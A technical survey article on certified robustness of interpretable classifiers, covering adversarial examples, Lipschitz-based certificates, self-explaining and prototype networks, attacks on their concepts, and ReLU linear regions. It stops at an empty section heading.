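# Certified robustness of interpretable models to small input changes

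## Robustness, certificates and interpretable models

Certified robustness is a proof that no sufficiently small change to a given input can alter a machine-learning model's output. Research on it grew out of the discovery that image classifiers with excellent test results fail on images that differ from ordinary ones too slightly for a viewer to notice. Interpretable models were developed separately, with the aim of letting a person follow how the model reached its answer, for instance by reading a short list of weights or a path through a decision tree.

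Interpretability and certified robustness are connected because many interpretable models limit how fast the model can change around an input. Designers have a reason to keep explanations stable, since an explanation that changes completely when one pixel changes is of little use. Many robustness proofs also rely mainly on a limit on the rate of change, but whether a particular limit is enough to prove robustness depends on the mathematics of each kind of model.

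### Adversarial examples and threat models

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of these failures to two groups working independently in 2013. Battista Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks with deliberately altered inputs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the same weakness in deep image classifiers and gave the altered inputs their usual name, adversarial examples.

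Szegedy's group used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. Much of their work was on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each a grid of 784 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier and a small neural network to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet 51% of them kept the right label.

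This contrast arises because a harmful change points in a particular direction, and random noise in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to it. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved that to change a linear classifier's prediction, random noise must typically be longer than the shortest harmful change by a factor on the order of the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 28 for 784 pixels. A model can therefore pass many noise tests even when a small change could still cause a wrong answer, which is why the field studies the worst case.

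The worst case depends on which input changes are considered, and this set of changes is called the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the term more broadly to include an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, arguing that without such assumptions no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. An attacker's knowledge matters less for a certificate, because the proof covers every input in the set, including those that only a fully informed attacker would find.

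The set usually contains all changes δ whose size, measured by a norm, is at most a radius ε. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. With two input features, the ℓ2 set is a disc around the input and the ℓ∞ set is a square. In high dimensions, the two norms can give very different sizes for the same change. Switching one MNIST pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms, while shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2.

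Neither norm matches what a person means by "the same picture". Moving a digit one pixel sideways doesn't change which digit it is, but it changes many pixels by a lot. The shifted image therefore falls outside most of these sets, and a certificate for those sets doesn't cover it.

### Robustness at a point, and the linear case

A classifier f is robust at an input x with radius ε if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ of size at most ε. It is robust at x up to the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. *MACER* (2020) calls this distance the "robust radius". A certificate is a proven lower bound on the robust radius, and the value of that bound is the certified radius. A certifier is sound if it never reports a radius larger than the true one, though the radius it reports may be much smaller.

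For a linear classifier, the bound equals the true distance. The classifier computes a score w·x + b and uses its sign to choose between two labels. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the label is positive. Changing x by δ changes the score by exactly w·δ, so the label stays positive as long as w·δ is greater than −8. The remaining step is to find the minimum of w·δ over all δ of size at most ε.

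The dual norm answers exactly this. For any norm, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of size at most 1, the definition in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021). A change of size ε can therefore lower the score by ε‖w‖\* and by no more. Setting this equal to the distance the score has to fall gives the radius:

r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

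Franceschi and colleagues prove the formula for all ℓp norms, where the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values.

In the example, the ℓ2 norm of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the radius is 8/5 = 1.6. The most damaging change of that length moves the two features in proportion to their weights. It is (−0.96, −1.28), and it leads to the point (2.04, −0.28), where the score is 0. Under ℓ∞, each feature can move by the full ε regardless of the other, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, and the radius is 8/7, about 1.14. Moving both features down by that amount also brings the score to 0. Under ℓ1, an attacker does best to change only the feature with the larger weight, so the radius is 8/4 = 2. The same input to the same model therefore has three different radii, and a radius is meaningless without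 its norm. Each guarantee covers only changes shorter than the radius, since a change of exactly that length can bring the score to zero.

The choice of norm matters more as the number of input dimensions grows, because many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that if the weights of a linear model have average magnitude m across n dimensions, an ℓ∞ change of size ε can shift the score by εmn. Suppose all 784 weights of a digit classifier have magnitude 0.1 and the score is again 8. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is 2.8, so the ℓ2 radius is 2.86. But the ℓ1 norm is 78.4, so the ℓ∞ radius is only 0.10.

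With more than two classes, a linear model computes one score per class and picks the highest. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. The formula gives a radius for each other class, with the difference between that class's score and the highest score in the numerator and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the denominator. The true radius is the smallest of these.

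These guarantees assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the ideal radius from the one a program computes, which may be slightly too large, making the guarantee unsound even for a linear classifier.

### Why true robust accuracy lies between two measurements

Few other models allow such a short calculation. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), explains that deciding exactly whether such a network is robust at a point is NP-complete. It also explains that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius. Researchers therefore usually bound the radius, using proofs to find a lower bound and attacks to find an upper bound.

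Four percentages describe a model's performance on a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the attacks tried. True robust accuracy, the quantity of interest, is the share that it labels correctly and for which it is robust at ε.

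True robust accuracy is at least certified accuracy and at most empirical robust accuracy. The lower bound holds because a sound certifier certifies only truly robust inputs, and the upper bound holds because correctly classified, truly robust inputs survive every attack within ε. For randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of an input, the lower bound holds only with a chosen confidence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the statistical correction in an appendix.

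Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the middle quantity for some small networks. They wrote the search for a harmful change as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and ran a solver on every test image until it found either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. The table converts their error rates to accuracies for four versions of one MNIST architecture, each trained for a different ε. The attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the model's error while staying inside the allowed set.

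| ε (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, earlier method | True robust accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

At ε = 0.1, the attack and the earlier certificate give robust accuracies within two points of each other, and either would do. At 0.4, the attack overstates robust accuracy by almost ten points and the earlier certificate understates it by more than thirteen, even though the network was trained to optimise that kind of certificate. The certificates are weaker still on networks that weren't trained this way. Tjeng and colleagues found cases in which the best certified radius was less than half the true one.

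*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports a gap of similar size for models that predict a number instead of a class. Over 82 test inputs, the smallest harmful change an attack found was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. That ratio alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a conservative proof and how much from a weak attack.

### Robust, certifiable and correct

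Brau and colleagues point out that whether a model is robust is logically independent of whether it has a certificate. The two are easy to confuse, but a model can resist every change in the threat model even when nobody has a practical way to prove it.

Two of Tjeng's networks come close to showing this in practice. They share an architecture and have almost the same empirical robust accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1 (95.89% and 95.90%). One was trained to optimise a certificate, and the solver determined whether the network was robust on every image, taking about 3.5 seconds per image. The other was trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training), and the solver needed 136 seconds per image and ran out of time on some. It proved this network robust on 92.79% of images and found adversarial examples that cap its true robust accuracy at 95.79%. The adversarially trained network may be just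 as robust as the other, but it is harder to certify.

Conversely, a model can be trivial to certify and hardly robust at all. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of them. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%. For a linear model this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ change of that size, so a proof would give the same error rate. A one-line calculation gives the exact robustness radius for each digit, and nearly all the radii are below 0.25.

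Better training does not always make a linear model more robust. According to a bound in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), when the average inputs of two classes are close together, every linear classifier with a low error rate has low robustness. The paper also includes the example of a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label and is robust but has a high error rate.

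The constant classifier also shows that a stable prediction can be wrong. No input change can alter its output, so its certified radius is infinite at every input, including those it misclassifies. A certificate at a misclassified input proves only that the model returns the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy corrects for this by counting an input only when the model classifies it correctly, but that check needs the true label, which is available for a test set but not in deployment. A user who receives a prediction with a certified radius therefore learns that the prediction is stable, but not whether it is correct.

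### Interpretable by design

A model is interpretable by design when its explanation consists of quantities that the model itself uses to reach the prediction. The linear classifier is the simplest example. Its score of 8 is 9 from one feature plus 4 from the other minus 5, with no further computation. The alternative is to apply a second procedure to a trained model, usually a neural network, to produce an explanation such as a heat map of influential pixels. This explanation may be helpful, but it can differ from what the model computes.

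Szegedy's group gave an early reason for caution about interpreting trained networks. Researchers had been interpreting single units by collecting the images that activated them most and noting what those images had in common. The group did the same for random combinations of units and found shared features that were just as meaningful, so the method did not justify treating individual units as the network's concepts.

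Models that are interpretable by design take several forms:

- A self-explaining network combines interpretable concepts h(x) with coefficients θ(x) that depend on the input, and offers both as its explanation.
- A prototype classifier labels an input by its distances to stored or learned examples.
- A decision tree asks a sequence of simple questions, and an additive model sums a separate curve for each feature.
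- A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "has a red beak", and then derives the label from those concepts alone.

An interpretable model outputs both a label and an explanation, and proving that one is robust does not necessarily show that the other is. For example, a model might have the score max(x₁, x₂) − 1 and give the name of the larger feature as its explanation. At the input (3.01, 3), the label is positive and stays positive until both features have fallen to 1, so its ℓ∞ radius is 2.01. The explanation is the first feature, but it changes to the second if the first falls and the second rises by slightly more than 0.005 each. The explanation's radius is therefore 0.005, about 400 times smaller than the label's.

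A linear model can have the opposite problem. If its explanation is the weight vector w, the explanation is the same at every input, but the label in the earlier example can change as soon as both features move by 1.14. Explanation stability, meaning that small input changes leave the explanation nearly unchanged, therefore needs its own definition and certificate.

### Lipschitz constants, penalties and constraints

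The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. If a score s has Lipschitz constant L, then |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. For the linear classifier, L is the dual norm of w, which is 5 when input distance is measured in ℓ2 and 7 when it is measured in ℓ∞. The radius formula above is thus the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. Deep networks can also be certified by dividing a margin by an upper bound on the constant. The constant is defined for the scores because the label jumps at the decision boundary, so no classifier with more than one possible label is Lipschitz in the strict sense.

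A global Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest point in the whole input space, which can be far from the input x being certified. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that global bounds can grow exponentially with a network's depth, and proves that bounding the Lipschitz constant on a ball around x is enough to exclude adversarial examples within that ball.

A proof of robustness needs a bound on the slope that holds everywhere between the input x and the edge of the certified region, because the slope at x alone can be misleading. For example, suppose a score equals 1 for inputs up to 0.01 and then falls by 1,000 per unit. Its slope at the input 0 is zero, which suggests stability, but the score reaches zero at 0.011.

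Designers can encourage a small Lipschitz constant with a penalty or enforce a limit on it. A penalty is a term added to the training objective that discourages large values without ruling them out. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, is a familiar example. When Szegedy and colleagues raised its strength from 0.0001 to 1 in a linear digit classifier, the average change needed to fool the model grew from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, and the test error grew from 7.4% to 20%. The decision boundary moved away from the data on average, but the penalty gave no guarantee for any particular digit.

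Penalties directly on the Lipschitz constant have the same limitation. Parseval networks, an early design that Brau and colleagues describe, add the term (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² for each weight matrix W, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries and β sets the penalty's strength. The term is zero exactly when WᵀW is the identity matrix I, and the layer then preserves ℓ2 distances and has Lipschitz constant 1. But training trades this term off against the classification loss, so the weights come close to satisfying this condition without any guarantee of reaching it. A certificate that assumes a constant of 1 could therefore report too large a radius.

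Enforcing a constraint by construction removes the competition. Training adjusts free parameters, and a fixed formula turns them into weights that have the property whatever the parameters are. In the linear case, training can choose any nonzero vector v, and the model uses w = v/‖v‖₂ as its weights. For example, v = (3, 4) gives w = (0.6, 0.8), which has ℓ2 norm 1. If the offset shrinks in the same proportion, to −1, the score at (3, 1) becomes 1.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.6, which equals the ℓ2 radius. The boundary has not moved, so the model is no more robust than before. The constraint only makes it possible to read the radius directly from the score, and larger radii still require training that produces larger margins.

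A model trained with a penalty can also be certified. For any linear classifier, computing ‖w‖\* after training completes the proof, regardless of how the model was trained. For a deep or input-dependent model, that computation is the difficult part. A low penalty value on the training data does not replace it, because training evaluated the penalty only at particular points.

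## Self-explaining networks and the stability penalty

A self-explaining network ends in a weighted sum that a person can read, with weights that change from one input to the next. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced the design, along with a training penalty intended to keep the weights stable around each input. The published design has no robustness certificate because the penalty does not limit how fast part of the model can change. A certificate would follow from two constants, but training neither limits nor computes them.

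### From linear regression to θ(x)·h(x)

The design starts from linear regression, which predicts f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say people can interpret such a model because its inputs are observed quantities, each coefficient shows how strongly and in which direction a feature affects the prediction, and the features' contributions add up without affecting one another.

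Self-explaining networks extend a linear model by letting its coefficients depend on the input. Leaving out the offset, the model becomes f(x) = θ(x)·x, where a neural network computes θ(x). This change alone makes the model nearly as flexible as any deep network and no easier to interpret. For any function F, choosing θ(x) = F(x)x/‖x‖² gives θ(x)·x = F(x) at every nonzero input. The coefficients have their usual meaning only if they stay nearly constant around the input, so that the model behaves there like a linear model with fixed weights.

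The next step replaces raw inputs with concepts, because a single pixel means little to a person. A second network, the concept encoder, turns the input into a short list h(x) of k numbers, each measuring how strongly one concept is present. The model is now

f(x) = θ(x)·h(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Experts can define the concepts in advance. Otherwise, the encoder learns them as part of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and then reconstruct it. A sparsity term pushes the encoder to represent each input with few concepts, and people interpret each concept by looking at the training images that activate it most. In one MNIST example, a concept that seemed to represent diagonal strokes counted strongly in favour of the predicted digit.

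With several classes, θ(x) contains one coefficient vector per class, and each class gets its own score. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concept values with their coefficients for the predicted class. The general definition allows other ways of combining the products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), as long as a larger product never lowers the score, but the experiments use the sum.

### The stability condition and its penalty

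Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define stability by comparing changes in the coefficients with changes in the concepts. The function θ is locally difference bounded by h if for every input x₀ there are a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ

This resembles a Lipschitz condition, except that the right-hand side measures the change in the concepts rather than the change in the input. The model is supposed to be linear in the concepts, so its coefficients should be similar for inputs with similar concepts. The paper also considers a global version, with one L for all pairs of inputs, but rejects it because it may be too restrictive for real data.

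Training doesn't enforce this inequality directly. If the coefficients really were constant, the chain rule would make the gradient of f equal to θ(x) times the Jacobian of h, the matrix of partial derivatives of each concept with respect to each input coordinate. The penalty is the size of the difference between the two:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Training adds this term, weighted by λ, to the classification loss. When the concepts are learned, it also adds a term for the autoencoder.

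By the product rule, the gradient of θ(x)·h(x) has one part from the changing concepts, θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x), and another from the changing coefficients. The penalty measures what remains after subtracting the first part, which is the sum of the coefficients' gradients, each multiplied by its concept's value. For example, if there is one input and h(x) = x and θ(x) = 1 + x, the prediction is x + x². At x = 2 its gradient is 5, while θ(x) times the derivative of h is 3, so the penalty is 2. At x = 0 the penalty is 0, even though the coefficient is changing just as fast there.

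With more than one concept, coefficient changes can also cancel. Suppose both concepts equal x and their coefficients are 1 + 1000(x − 1) and 1 − 1000(x − 1). The prediction is always 2x, and the penalty is zero at every input. But when x moves from 1 to 1.002, the second coefficient moves from 1 to −1, so that concept's contribution in the explanation changes from positive to negative. The example uses duplicate concepts, which the sparsity term is supposed to discourage, but cancellation doesn't depend on duplicates. The penalty restricts only one weighted combination of the coefficients' gradients, so it can be small while the individual coefficients change quickly.

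### What the stability experiments measured

To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched the neighbourhood of each test input for the point x′ that maximises

‖θ(x′) − θ(x)‖ / ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

Self-explaining networks allowed a gradient-based search. The other explanation methods were tested with a black-box search limited to 200 evaluations, or 40 for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs near the input.

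Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's poster for the paper shows the results for one handwritten 7. The self-explaining network had a ratio of 0.01, LIME had 6.23, and five methods based on gradients or on hiding parts of the image had between 0.91 and 1.66. Self-explaining networks also had much lower ratios than the other methods on the larger test sets.

These numbers are on different scales. The ratio for a self-explaining network is the change in coefficients per unit of change in the concepts, while for the other methods it is the change in the explanation per unit of change in the pixels. The scale of the concepts is also partly arbitrary, since multiplying every concept by 100 and dividing every coefficient by 100 leaves all predictions unchanged but divides the ratio by 10,000. Comparing 0.01 with 6.23 therefore doesn't show how much more stable the self-explaining network is when the image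 changes by a given amount.

Comparisons between self-explaining networks trained with and without the penalty are more informative. On a breast cancer dataset and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores, stronger penalties gave lower ratios. A mild penalty often raised accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell as the penalty grew. On MNIST, accuracy was only slightly lower with the strongest penalty, at 98.7% with λ = 1 compared with 99.11% with λ = 0. In one COMPAS example, two people differed only in the variable recording whether they were African American, and the network trained with the penalty gave them more similar explanations than the one trained without it.

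*Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a review by four graduate students who rebuilt the model from the paper, partly confirms this. The students reached similar accuracies on MNIST and COMPAS, but found that accuracy fell considerably more under stronger penalties than the original paper reported. They also mention an apparent major bug in a public version of the code, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had not officially released. The evidence therefore supports a trade-off between stability and accuracy, but the size of that trade-off is less certain.

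None of these measurements can be used as L in a certificate, because a proof needs an upper bound on L. The search, like an adversarial attack, can miss the worst point, so it gives only a lower bound.

### Why the condition gives no certificate

A model can satisfy the stability condition perfectly and still have a very small robust radius. One example is a model with a single concept h(x) = 1000x and a constant coefficient θ(x) = 1, where the sign of the score f(x) decides the label. The coefficient never changes, so the condition holds everywhere with L = 0. The penalty is zero at every input because the gradient of f and the product of θ and the derivative of h are both 1000. But an input with a score of 1 has a radius of only 0.001, and a steeper encoder would make the radius even smaller.

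This happens because the condition limits how much θ can change relative to the change in h, but doesn't limit how much h changes. If a tiny change in the input greatly changes the concepts, the condition allows the coefficients to change greatly too.

The definition also requires only that some L and δ exist at each input, and they may differ from one input to the next. When the concepts are the raw inputs, every smooth θ qualifies, even θ(x) = sin(1,000,000x), with L = 1,000,000. A certificate needs specific values that hold across the whole region it covers. In the reviews released by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, one reviewer made a related objection, arguing that the limit on θ makes the model interpretable only in a very small region around the current input.

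When h compresses the input, the definition is much harder to satisfy. With 784 pixels and 12 concepts, there are at least 772 independent directions in which a small step leaves the concepts unchanged to first order. The coefficients must also stay unchanged to first order in those directions, because otherwise no finite L works. The network that computes θ takes the image itself as input, and nothing in its architecture makes the coefficients behave this way.

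The penalty doesn't close these gaps, because training evaluates it only at the training inputs, and even a penalty of zero everywhere doesn't imply a small L, as the cancellation example shows.

### The certificate that known constants would give

Suppose nevertheless that both rates of change were known. For two classes, let θ(x) be the difference between their coefficient vectors, so that the margin is m(x) = θ(x)·h(x). Let H be the Lipschitz constant of the encoder h on a ball of radius r around x, and suppose that θ satisfies the stability inequality with constant L throughout the same ball. If each class's coefficients satisfy the inequality with constant L₀, then L = 2L₀ suffices. All norms are ℓ2.

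For a changed input x′ in the ball, the change in the margin splits into two parts:

m(x′) − m(x) = (θ(x′) − θ(x))·h(x′) + θ(x)·(h(x′) − h(x))

The concepts move by at most Hr, so the coefficients move by at most LHr, and the length of h(x′) is at most ‖h(x)‖ + Hr. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ LHr(‖h(x)‖ + Hr) + ‖θ(x)‖Hr

The label can't change while the right-hand side is smaller than the margin. Setting the two equal and writing u = Hr gives a quadratic equation:

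Lu² + (L‖h(x)‖ + ‖θ(x)‖)u = m(x)

The certified radius is the equation's positive solution divided by H. With a margin of 1, ‖θ(x)‖ = 2, ‖h(x)‖ = 1 and L = 1, the equation is u² + 3u = 1, and u is about 0.303. The radius is therefore about 0.30 if H = 1 and about 0.030 if H = 10. The table gives the radius for other values of the constants, with the same margin and lengths.

| | H = 1 | H = 10 | H = 100 |
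|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| L = 1 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.0030 |
| L = 10 | 0.078 | 0.0078 | 0.00078 |

Reducing L from 1 to 0, which makes the coefficients constant, increases the radius only from 0.30 to 0.50. Reducing H tenfold always increases the radius tenfold. In this example, the published training method controls L but not H, even though H is more important.

The bound is sound but conservative. It would be exact only if the concepts moved directly against θ(x) and directly away from the origin at the same time. That would require θ(x) and h(x) to point in opposite directions, which would make the margin negative. With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest radius over all rival classes, as in the linear case.

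For example, if someone computes L and H only on a ball of radius 0.1, the certificate can't exceed 0.1, even if the equation gives a larger radius. A larger ball raises that limit but can also raise the constants.

If K is a Lipschitz constant of θ with respect to the input, the coefficients move by at most Kr, so K can replace LH in the bound. This version is more practical because K can be finite even where compression by h rules out any finite L. Both versions also limit how far the concepts and coefficients can move, which is a starting point for certifying the explanation.

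### Concepts that change while the label holds

Attacks confirm that the encoder is a weak point. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) looked for small image changes that alter the concepts without changing the predicted label. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST and attacked it with projected gradient descent, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

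The attack takes an image, such as a 9, and a target image with a different label, such as a 2. It changes the 9 so that its concept values approach those of the 2, while a second term in the objective penalizes any change in the predicted label. In the example shown, the altered image still looks like a 9 and the network still labels it 9, but its concept values are close to those of the 2.

Zheng and colleagues then ran the attack across the test set. For each image, they measured the distance from its altered concepts to the closest concepts among 100 random images with other labels. This distance was typically smaller than the distance from an unaltered image to its nearest neighbour with the same label. An altered 9 could therefore have concepts closer to those of another digit than the concepts of ordinary 9s are to one another.

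The coefficients hardly moved. This surprised the researchers, who had expected them to change as if the input were the target digit. A plausible explanation is that the coefficients carry much of the information about the class. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately put most of the model's capacity into θ, and if θ(x) still favours a 9, the sum can favour a 9 even when the concepts resemble those of a 2.

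The original stability measure would not detect this failure. It divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts, so an attack that changes the concepts a lot and the coefficients very little produces a ratio close to zero, which indicates high stability.

The study's second model, PrototypeDL, is a clearer example of the same point. This network, which Oscar Li and colleagues published in 2018, compresses an image and computes its distances to learned prototypes, each of which can be displayed as an image. The distances serve as h(x), and a final layer combines them using the same weights for every input. The stability ratio is therefore exactly zero everywhere, the best possible value.

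Zheng and colleagues trained a version with 15 prototypes and again allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. This time the attack was designed to increase the distances to prototypes of the correct digit and reduce the others without changing the label. For one image of a 2, the distances to the two prototypes of a 2 rose from 0.23 and 0.34 to 1.29 and 1.12. The nearest prototype was now a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a 2 because its final layer weighs all 15 distances. Across the test set, the average distance to prototypes of the correct digit became about the same as the distance to the closest wrong digit. Before the attack, almost all images had been closer to the correct digit.

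The attack can change each of 784 pixels by 0.3, which allows a total change of up to 8.4 in ℓ2 length. For the image of the 2, the 15 distances moved by about 2.4 in ℓ2 length, which an encoder with H of only 0.3 could produce. The attack therefore shows that a moderate limit such as H = 1 would be too weak to guarantee stable concepts against changes of this size, but it doesn't show that the encoder was unusually steep. The radius of 0.30 in the worked example is also measured in ℓ2 length, so on MNIST it covers a change of only about 0.011 per pixel when all pixels change equally.

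### Labels that change while the explanation holds

The opposite failure also occurs. In *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues attacked a self-explaining network that classifies device software as benign programs, malware or security tools. They turned the first 1,024 bytes of each program into a small grey image and trained the network with eight concepts and no stability penalty. The network was 99.38% accurate on unaltered images, but projected gradient descent reduced its accuracy to about 3% by changing pixel values by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

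The attack barely changed the direction of the explanations. The average cosine similarity before and after the attack was 0.978 for the concepts, 0.992 for the coefficients and 0.957 for their products, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

They conclude that the attack mainly affects how the model combines concepts and coefficients. But that combination is a fixed sum with no parameters of its own, so the attack can act only through small changes in its terms. Such changes can change the label when the margin is small compared with the terms. Suppose the concepts are (10, 10) and the coefficient difference between two classes is (1, −0.9), so the margin is 10 − 9 = 1. If the concepts change to (9.4, 10.6), the margin becomes 9.4 − 9.54 = −0.14 and the label changes, although the cosine similarity between the two concept vectors is 0.998. High similarity therefore can't replace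 a bound that accounts for the margin.

The self-explaining design also didn't make the label more robust. A conventional network with almost the same number of parameters kept an accuracy of 46% under the same attack. These results come from one dataset and one training run, and 97.91% of the programs are benign, so a classifier that always answers "benign" would be more accurate than either network under attack. The experiment also provides little evidence about the stability penalty, since training didn't use it. *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness* (Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov, 2025) reports that single-step attacks also lowered the accuracy of a self-explaining network on MNIST, though some of these attacks altered the concept values directly instead of the image.

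### Later attempts to limit the encoder

As remedies, Zheng and colleagues proposed training the encoder on attacked inputs or adding a local Lipschitz condition on h with respect to the input. Not every later model does one of these. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) still uses the 2018 training loss, which has no term for the encoder's rate of change.

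*Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a student project by Günther, Höhn and Schnuck, followed the second suggestion. Their encoder learns to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart, and a further penalty discourages its output from changing quickly with the input. They repeated the concept attack with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. On the original design, the attack again brought an image's concepts about as close to those of another class as images of the same class normally are to each other, but it rarely did so on the new design. This is evidence that limiting how quickly h changes helps, but the limit is again a penalty, which gives no value for H.

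In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) add random noise to each training input of a deep prototype classifier and penalize the encoder if its output moves more than a chosen factor times the length of the noise. They acknowledge that the encoder's true Lipschitz constant will in practice be higher than this factor, and they describe the resulting robustness as empirical, not certified.

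Random neighbours can miss a steep direction almost entirely, for the same reason that random noise is much less harmful than an attack. For example, a single concept h(x) = w·x on 784 pixels with ‖w‖ = 28 has a Lipschitz constant of 28, but a random input change of length 1 typically changes h by only about 1. If training penalized only changes in h more than 4 times the size of the input change, fewer than one random neighbour in 15,000 would trigger the penalty, although the true constant is seven times that limit.

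*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026), which studies attacks on concept bottleneck models, instead assumes that h has a Lipschitz constant. It shows that moving the concepts by a given distance requires an input change of at least that distance divided by the constant. The proof is correct, and it is the same step that limits the movement of the concepts to Hr in the bound above. The paper justifies the assumption by pointing to bounded activations, finite weights and normalization layers. These may ensure that a constant exists, but they don't show that it is small, and a certificate needs its value or an upper bound on it.

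Computing such a bound is difficult but possible for some networks. Khan and colleagues note that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes upper bounds for deep feedforward networks, using optimisation problems that take the input region into account. It can also treat a chosen part of a network separately. Such a method could supply the H and K required for the conditional certificate if it were applied to the encoder and to the network that computes θ. The alternative is to build the encoder from layers whose constants are known in advance, as in the designs that Brau and colleagues survey.

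## Certificates from linear regions in ReLU networks

A self-explaining network is trained to behave like a linear model around each input, but there is no guarantee of how far that behaviour extends. A network built from ReLU units is exactly linear around almost every input, and a short calculation gives the distance over which it stays linear. Within that distance, the exact radius formula for linear classifiers applies. The resulting certificate takes little compute, but in ordinary networks the distance is tiny. Researchers have therefore trained networks to enlarge it and developed proofs that hold beyond it.

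### Activation patterns and walls

Each ReLU unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset. The unit is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. The activation pattern at an input x is the list of units that are on. As long as the pattern stays the same, the units that are on output their z and the rest output zero, so the network computes a single affine function Vx + a. Multiplying the weight matrices layer by layer, with the rows of the off units set to zero, gives the local weights V.

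All inputs with the same activation pattern form a linear region. Inside it, each hidden unit's pre-activation z is also an affine function of the input, v·x + c, and the unit switches on or off where this function reaches zero. Each unit therefore contributes a flat wall, and the walls enclose a convex region. Only inputs exactly on a wall have no single pattern, and together they have zero volume.

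A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how this works:

f(x) = 0.6·max(0, x₁) + 0.8·max(0, x₂) − 0.6

The sign of f decides the label. The two axes separate the linear regions, which are the four quadrants. The local weights are (0.6, 0.8) when both inputs are positive and (0.6, 0) when only x₁ is positive.

Inside a linear region, the network computes θ(x)·x plus an offset, where the coefficients θ(x) are constant. These coefficients are the gradient of the score, which many explanation methods present as the importance of each input feature.

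### The distance to the wall and to the boundary

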